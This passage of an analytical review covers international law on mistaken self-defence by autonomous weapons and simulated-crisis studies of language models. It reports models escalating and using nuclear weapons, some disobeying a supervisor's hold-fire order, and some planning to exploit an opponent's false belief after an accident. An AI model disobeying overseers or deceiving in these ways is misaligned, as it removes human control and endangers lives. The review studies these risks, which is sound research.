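| Required intent | The state must have meant to use force against | A strike on militants in one country strays into another |
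|---|---|---|
| Specific | The particular target it hit | No breach against the second country |
| Hostile | The particular state it hit | No breach against the second country |
| General | Somebody | Breach |

None of these would cover a surveillance drone that malfunctions and crashes into a village. Buchan rejects all three, partly because they would leave such gaps and partly because a state's intent is so hard to prove.

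Buchan's evidence from state practice is mixed. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the target planners had used an outdated map. China called this a breach of international law "whether deliberate or not", but, as Buchan acknowledges, it did not cite the ban on force. Recent statements on cyber operations are more helpful to him, since Australia and New Zealand both count effects that a state intended *or* should reasonably have expected. Still, these are only a few governments, and they were not writing about weapons that choose their own targets.

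Buchan would replace intent with causation. A state would be responsible for harm that would not have occurred without its action and that a reasonable state could have foreseen when it launched the system. If a drone crashes in a storm that forecasters had predicted, the state that launched it is responsible, but not if it was a freak storm. A state that deploys a badly tested system can foresee that it might do almost anything, so the state is responsible for almost everything the system does.

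This test is stricter than negligence. Suppose a state plants a computer virus in a nuclear plant's isolated network and takes reasonable steps to keep it there. A technician accidentally releases it, and it does damage in other countries. Buchan holds the state responsible despite its precautions, because it is foreseeable that viruses escape.

### Three accidents at sea

Ashley Deeks, who co-wrote the paper that opened the debate, returned to the subject in 2026 by describing three hypothetical accidents involving armed underwater drones.

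In the first, State A's drones stay at sea indefinitely, ready to fire missiles at the source of an attack or of an imminent threat. They have passed the military's standard tests. When two warships from State B sail peacefully through A's waters, the drones mistake this for the start of an attack and sink them.

The second accident results from sabotage. State B corrupts the data that A uses to train its drones, knowing that they may then fire at harmless objects. The drones mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

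In the third, both sides have drones, and neither has tested them against other drones. A's drones approach B's just outside A's territorial sea and use active sonar to study them. B's drones are trained to jam such sonar, and they do. A's are trained to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. B's are trained to defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they launch missiles and sink A's drones.

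Deeks considers three standards of care. Under strict liability, a state that uses force when no attack was coming has broken the law, however careful it was. Under objective reasonableness, it has not broken the law if it acted in good faith and did what a reasonable state would have done. Her "abundance of caution" standard also requires the state, before deployment, to have very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against an opposing AI system. She thinks the reasonableness standard may already require these checks, but if governments disagree, she wants them to adopt the higher standard.

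| Accident | Strict liability | Objective reasonableness | Abundance of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system | A | Perhaps nobody, if A can prove that it took reasonable care; otherwise A | Very probably A |
| Poisoned system | A, unless an excuse such as force majeure applies; B too, if it caused the strike | Probably A, if its tests should have revealed the poisoning; perhaps not, if B hacked a well-protected system later. B, if it could foresee the strike | A, unless its security was very strong and B's skill was unforeseeable. B, as under reasonableness |
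| Competing systems | B, unless A's warning shots were really an armed attack; A, if warning shots count as force | Both, for failing to foresee the escalation | Both, more clearly |

Deeks herself applies strict liability only to the flawed system, so the other two entries in that column are inferences from the rule.

For the flawed system, she would place the burden of proof on A and have it switch off the drones and retest them. A might have to pay for the ships even if its mistake was lawful. Under the higher standard, she thinks A probably did not take enough care, because thorough testing should have prevented the error. But no amount of testing can rule out a rare error. If a court treated every accident as proof of poor testing, the abundance of caution standard would in practice become strict liability.

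A's responsibility for the poisoned system depends largely on when the system was compromised. Reasonable security and testing should stop or reveal poisoning before A's weapons review. If B hacks the drones afterwards, A may plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the law. That excuse fails if A contributed to the situation or accepted the risk, and some lawyers would say that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons accepts the risk of hacking. Buchan would reach a similar result to force majeure if A was reasonably confident of its security, because he treats the hack as a new cause that breaks the link between A's launch and the harm.

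If B could foresee that A's machines would launch missiles, there is a good argument that B caused unlawful force against C, even though it acted through those machines. Deeks adds that B arguably broke the laws of war too, by enabling an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. C has been hit by A's missiles and has to decide quickly whether to strike back. Deeks thinks A would have to contact C at once and perhaps open its forensic data to C's investigators. Most navies would be reluctant to do that, but the alternative might be a war with a country that A had no dispute with.

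The competing systems are a harder case because no single component has to malfunction. Each response can at least be defended on its own. The United States, for example, does not regard warning shots as a use of force. Deeks still finds A's settings doubtful, since jamming is not very threatening and A's drones could have tried milder warnings. She is less sure about B, whose drones faced gunfire in international waters but had nobody aboard to protect. She suggests that such an encounter might have been rare enough in 2015 to count as force majeure, but that A and B should both have foreseen it now that so many states use underwater drones. Her extra checks would have included trials against rival systems and a higher threshold for responding to other drones.

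Leys's first-blow rule would have stopped this sequence before the missiles. The warning shots hit nothing and threatened no one, so B's drones would have held their fire. The rule would not have saved B's warships in the first accident, because A's drones had classified their attack as protecting people.

### Whether a reasonable mistake excuses

Leys and Deeks both favour an "objective" test but define it differently. Leys requires that an attack really was coming, while Deeks requires that the state had objectively reasonable grounds to think so. A careful state that makes an honest mistake has therefore broken the law under Leys's test but may not have under Deeks's.

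Leys can cite *Nicaragua*, in which the judges held that force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack. Force cannot be necessary to respond to an attack that does not exist. He can also cite *Oil Platforms*, which treats the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". Johnston's view that an armed attack has no subjective element fits his position too, although she writes about what counts as an attack, not about whether a mistaken state is excused.

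Deeks relies on how states reacted after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it was mistaken about the facts, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several others seemed to agree. Buchan cites the same case for the opposite view, since Iran told the Court that a mistake would not have made shooting down the airliner "any less unlawful". Neither position is strong evidence by itself, because Iran was suing and the United States was defending itself, and the two governments settled in 1996 before the Court ruled.

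The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose work Deeks uses, supports an excuse only for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions, when there is no time to deliberate. That makes sense for a captain with four minutes to identify an aircraft. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that engineers spent years designing, because the state had plenty of time to deliberate before the weapon encountered a foreign ship. That time to deliberate is a better argument for Deeks's extra checks than AI's general riskiness, which may decline as the systems improve.

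One possible compromise between excusing the state and condemning it is the idea of "war torts", which Leys borrows from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. A state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapon did without accepting moral blame. The United States did something close to this when it paid the families of the airliner's passengers without admitting legal liability. Leys also thinks leaders may find it useful to blame a glitch. In June 2019 Donald Trump suggested that an Iranian officer had shot down an American drone by mistake, which made it easier not to retaliate. But the more readily governments accept that excuse, the more tempting it becomes to use it after a deliberate strike.

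### Design, activation or firing

A judgement that an attack is imminent must concern a particular attack. Engineers designing a weapon have no attack to judge, so they can only write or train a condition under which the weapon will fire. Deeks nevertheless looks mainly at the design stage, with its data, tests and review. Kleczkowska, who finds no general bar on using autonomous weapons in self-defence, looks at programming and activation. Buchan considers what a state could foresee at launch. Leys applies the Caroline formula to the moment of firing, and Roscini wants someone to keep checking necessity and proportionality while the force continues.

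For a weapon like Phalanx, the choice between these moments makes little difference, because a captain who switches it to automatic during a missile raid has in effect judged the attack himself a few minutes early. Deeks's drones, however, stay at sea indefinitely. Whoever launches them cannot know which ships will pass next year, so either the machine judges whether an attack is imminent or nobody does. The legal objections to letting a machine judge this are therefore much stronger for weapons with long deployments and broad conditions for firing than for a ship's last line of defence.

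Whether a mistake was reasonable can also depend on which moment a court examines. Suppose a fleet of such drones meets 1,000 harmless ships a year and wrongly attacks one in every 1,000. A court that looks at the moment of firing might see a system that is right about harmless ships 99.9% of the time and call the error an unlucky exception. But at launch, the state could expect about one mistaken attack a year, with a 63% chance of at least one. On Buchan's test, the state would have trouble calling that unforeseeable. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, engineers would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take some 300,000 test encounters without a mistake, or 300 years of the fleet's normal traffic.

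## From 2020: escalation in simulated crises

If a machine fires by mistake, the other side's response determines whether a war follows. No publicly known war has begun with two countries' autonomous weapons firing at each other. The evidence about escalation therefore comes mostly from wargames, in which people or AI models act out a crisis, and from reasoning about how such a crisis might develop.

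### How automation could widen a conflict

Automation can reduce the time rivals have to make decisions without giving either an advantage. Suppose two rival navies each need 60 seconds to approve a shot. One automates the approval and cuts this to 10 seconds, then the other does the same. Neither is faster than the other, but both have lost 50 seconds in which someone might have noticed a mistake.

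Two systems can also react to each other in ways that neither side tested, as in Deeks's example of drones that escalate from sonar to jamming to missiles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that even well-tested systems could produce catastrophic outcomes when forces deploy them together.

Software may also misread attempts to de-escalate. A frigate captain who wants to end a confrontation might slow down, turn away slightly and point the guns elsewhere. An officer on the other ship would probably understand, but a program that scores only range and radio silence would still rate the frigate as a threat. The strategy scholar James Johnson argued in 2020 that software which replaces human empathy and intuition in strategic decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing". That seems too strong, since intuition also misled the crew of the Vincennes, but he is right that a program can only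 respond to signals it has been taught to recognise.

Leaders may take more risks when no crew is in danger. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby.

### How it could calm one

The same incident also shows how the absence of a crew can limit a conflict. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Because nobody was aboard, Iran was more willing to shoot and the United States was less willing to retaliate. Whether uncrewed weapons make war more likely depends on which effect is larger, which can't be determined from one incident.

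Machines do not get tired or frightened, and they do not seek revenge. Software reading the altitude data on the USS Vincennes would not have reported that the climbing airliner was descending. But designers can build in the equivalent of fear by setting a very low threshold for using force.

AI could also give leaders better evidence. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's most stabilising use may be to explore many possible crises and show where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders could contain it. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, using only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about military posture and material constraints, but were less reliable in politically ambiguous situations with many actors. This suggests that they would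 be better at assessing an opponent's capabilities than its intentions, and judging whether an attack is imminent requires both. The models also predicted rapid containment at first, and later described a wider and longer conflict.

### Wargames with human players

In 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes an early wargame on this subject. Players represented countries whose forces included AI and autonomous systems. They set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

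Autonomy makes some sense as a signal, because a threat is more believable if the person making it has given up the power to back down. But an opponent cannot easily see a software setting, and one who learns of it may take it for preparation to attack. The RAND team also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. They called the work exploratory, and a single game can show that a sequence of events is possible but not how likely it is.

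A journalist described playing in a 2025 Hoover Institution game in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. He played a Chinese general whose side had taken what it thought was a cautious approach to an AI-enabled system. The system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some people on board, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction was scripted, so the game tested how people respond to such an accident rather than how often one would happen.

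### The first language-model games

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues replaced the human players with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, eight copies of the same model led one country each for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, running each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

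All five models escalated at first, and arms races developed. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally and unpredictably used violence or nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. The models were told to pursue their countries' objectives, which is a broader instruction than to defend. The neutral scenario began without an attack, so the first model to use violence in it was not responding to one.

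Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4 with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

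The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. In simulations, some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. An order to hold fire is about the simplest threshold a commander can set, so disobeying it is more worrying than misjudging a complicated crisis.

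### Changing the instructions

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added short instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. One instruction was for the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of an unwanted response, and another was to write down strategies for de-escalation.

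| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Planning instruction | 4.61 | 28% |
| De-escalation instruction | 2.76 | 57% |

In the original version, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across eight countries and ten games. There was no starting attack to justify any of them. The de-escalation instruction reduced the number to zero, though some escalation remained in every version. The drop to zero is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if most of the six actions came from one game in which countries were retaliating against each other.

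Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result supports a narrower claim, that experiments with careless prompts overstate the escalation a careful user would get. It also shows that whoever writes the prompt can set a threshold for force in fewer than 50 words, much as an operator would with a setting on a machine. Someone who wanted a more aggressive adviser could presumably change the prompt just as easily.

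The experiment also measured unnecessary escalation but not failure to respond to a real attack. Because the neutral scenario contains no attacker at the start, a model that never fought would look perfect. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A commander would need to know whether the same instruction makes a model miss a real attack, and testing that would take a second set of games in which an attack is coming.

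Restraint in starting a conflict also differs from restraint during one. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and measured which targets the models chose rather than who fired first. All three attacked civilian objects, with Llama 3.1 choosing an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 choosing 0.90. The average civilian toll of the chosen strikes, as scored on Drinkall's scale, rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. A military system that behaved this way would accept more civilian harm as a crisis went on, even if nobody changed its settings.

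### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

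At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the program randomly escalated a lesser nuclear action to simulate an accident.

Payne's rules made one state the aggressor and the other the defender, so a model that struck first might just have been playing its role. The briefing for First Strike, the most relevant scenario, stated with "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear attack and might launch within hours. It added that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Both players apparently received this briefing, so the scenario itself gave each a reason to fear a surprise attack by the other.

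The models responded very differently to this evidence. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. It reasoned that nuclear war had already begun, because its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three times while increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons, and it was trying to preempt a larger attack. In another game, Claude opened by offering to return to the starting lines. As a good adviser should, it questioned the evidence that the briefing told it to act on, pointing out that a separate profile of the opponent rated the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps". Gemini then de-escalated, and Claude gradually built up pressure and won.

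GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, so the difference may partly reflect the scenarios themselves. In one game with a deadline, the model was behind in territory on the last turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The last-window test in international law relies on a similar argument. Tests of military models should include deadlines, because a model that seems cautious without them may not be cautious when it faces one.

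### A test of eight models

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published results for eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They asked the models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crisis scenarios. The possible answers were not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They put real countries in the role of the state being advised, changed the order of the answers and asked every question five times.

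Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The models advised a state in a crisis but were not specifically told to defend it. The published rates do not separate first strikes from responses to an attack. Some versions included a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was strategic, these additions raised the combined rate of nuclear threats and use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

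The country mattered more, with the combined rate averaging 31% when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias, but it means that two opposing governments could ask the same model about similar situations and receive different thresholds.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. But stability does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

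These results look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because the studies counted different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. The remaining gap between 47% and 95% probably comes largely from the rules and stories of the games.

### What a simulation leaves out

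Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side acted more forcefully, and a large enough lead won the game. The simulation did not show the models the numbers attached to their options, but it did show them the changes in territory. A concession could not win the game, so the absence of any concessions is weak evidence of what the same models would advise a government whose main goal was its citizens' survival.

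Payne's prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, three allies would reconsider their alliances if the leader backed down. In another, he acknowledged the nuclear taboo in the briefing and then wrote that "all options must be considered". Restraint could therefore hurt a leader politically, but there were no voters to punish a leader for starting a nuclear war, no frightened relatives and no allies who might leave because of recklessness. Real leaders do weigh such consequences, as Golda Meir did when she decided against striking first in 1973. Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different behaviour in different models, so the wording cannot explain all of it. His reply supports comparing models with each other, but gives little reason to use the rates to predict a real crisis.

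The average score in Rivera's game also mixes how often a model escalates with how severely. A peaceful action scores −2 points at the lowest and a nuclear strike scores 60, so it takes at least 30 peaceful actions to offset one nuclear strike. Weighting nuclear war heavily is reasonable, but readers need separate counts to tell frequency from severity, and Elbaum and Panter provide them.

Developers have already released newer models than those tested, and a military version with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave differently again. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which AI players handled a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It could be the training data, later training, the prompt or the rules of the game, and each would need a different remedy.

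### Flash war and flash crashes

A "flash war" is a spiral of automated attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares it with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading amplified a fall in American share prices. Prices dropped by about 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

In a simple model of a spiral, country A answers each attack with *a* times as much force, and country B with *b* times as much. Each round trip multiplies the force by *a* × *b*, so the attacks grow if this product is greater than 1. If both countries answer with 1.2 times what they received, the factor is 1.44, and after ten round trips the attacks are 38 times as large as the first. At 20 seconds per round trip, that takes 200 seconds. But if B answers with only 0.6 times what it received, the factor falls to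 0.72, and after ten round trips less than 4% of the original force remains.

One country can therefore stop the spiral by restraining its own machines, even if the other does not change its settings. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who modelled arms races in the 1930s, similarly found that stability depends on both sides' reactions taken together. But by restraining its machines, B would suffer more damage than it inflicted while the exchange lasted, and an opponent who knew its settings might exploit them.

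Most other work on flash wars relies on analogy or imagined scenarios. For example, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes leaders who show toughness by programming red lines into fleets of drones. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line, and the fighting spreads into a world war. The story illustrates how such a war could start but provides no evidence of how likely that is.

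| Feature | Flash Crash | Two opposing forces |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping it | An exchange can halt trading for everyone | No authority can order both sides to stop |
| Reversing it | Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades | Nobody can reverse a death or the loss of a ship |
| Speed | Orders take fractions of a second | Jamming can be as fast, but missiles take minutes and ships may take hours |
| Limits | Traders can keep buying and selling the same shares | Forces use up the weapons they have within range |
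| Information | Traders see the same prices | Each side hides its sensors, rules and losses |

The comparison helps explain how sensible rules can combine badly, but a war would be harder to stop than the crash and, in some ways, slower. During the crash, the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Two navies have no equivalent mechanism. Forces that are far apart, however, cannot destroy each other in five seconds. A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces already within range, or in jamming and cyber attacks, and it would more likely begin as a short local battle than as a full war. People would then decide whether to continue, probably with poor information and under pressure to avenge any dead.

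### Brakes

Governments could build a delay into counterattacks without weakening their defences against incoming weapons. For example, a ship might shoot down missiles automatically but need an officer's approval to fire at whoever launched them. Interception alone gives the other side little to respond to, so the automatic response in the model above falls close to zero. But the launcher may fire again or escape while the officer decides.

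Distance also provides a delay. Two drone boats that start 20 km apart and approach each other at 20 metres per second each take more than eight minutes to meet. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that countries might agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. Such a limit would be easier to check than one written in software, because the other side could see a boat cross it. The need for these limits is greatest in disputed waters, but governments are also least likely to accept them there.

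Horowitz and Scharre also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, for example by aiming guns at them, which removed some behaviour that a captain might mistake for hostile intent. Existing rules fit uncrewed vessels badly. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS who convened a wargame on the problem, found that some agreements require precautions such as lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel cannot have, and that others cover only craft with crews, according to Breaking Defense. New rules could specify how close an uncrewed boat may come to other vessels and which signals it must send and recognise, and engineers could turn these requirements directly into settings.

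A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could prevent the next one. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. One government could use the channel to tell the other that a weapon had malfunctioned and that its forces had switched it off.

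An incident channel works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The government that receives the message must also believe it, and that is difficult because a government that attacked on purpose could claim a malfunction too. Payne's games also show a temptation to hide real accidents. When the program accidentally escalated a model's action, only that model was informed, and it could have admitted the accident in a public statement. Some models instead planned to use the opponent's mistaken impression to appear more dangerous. An incident channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance what evidence to exchange, such as sensor records and proof that the weapons were off.

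Laws can also keep some decisions with people. Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. It would not stop a clash between conventional drones from causing a crisis in which a president has to make such a decision. A treaty on how military models behave would be harder to enforce than a limit on where boats may go, because there is no method yet for verifying that an advanced model will not choose catastrophic escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out.
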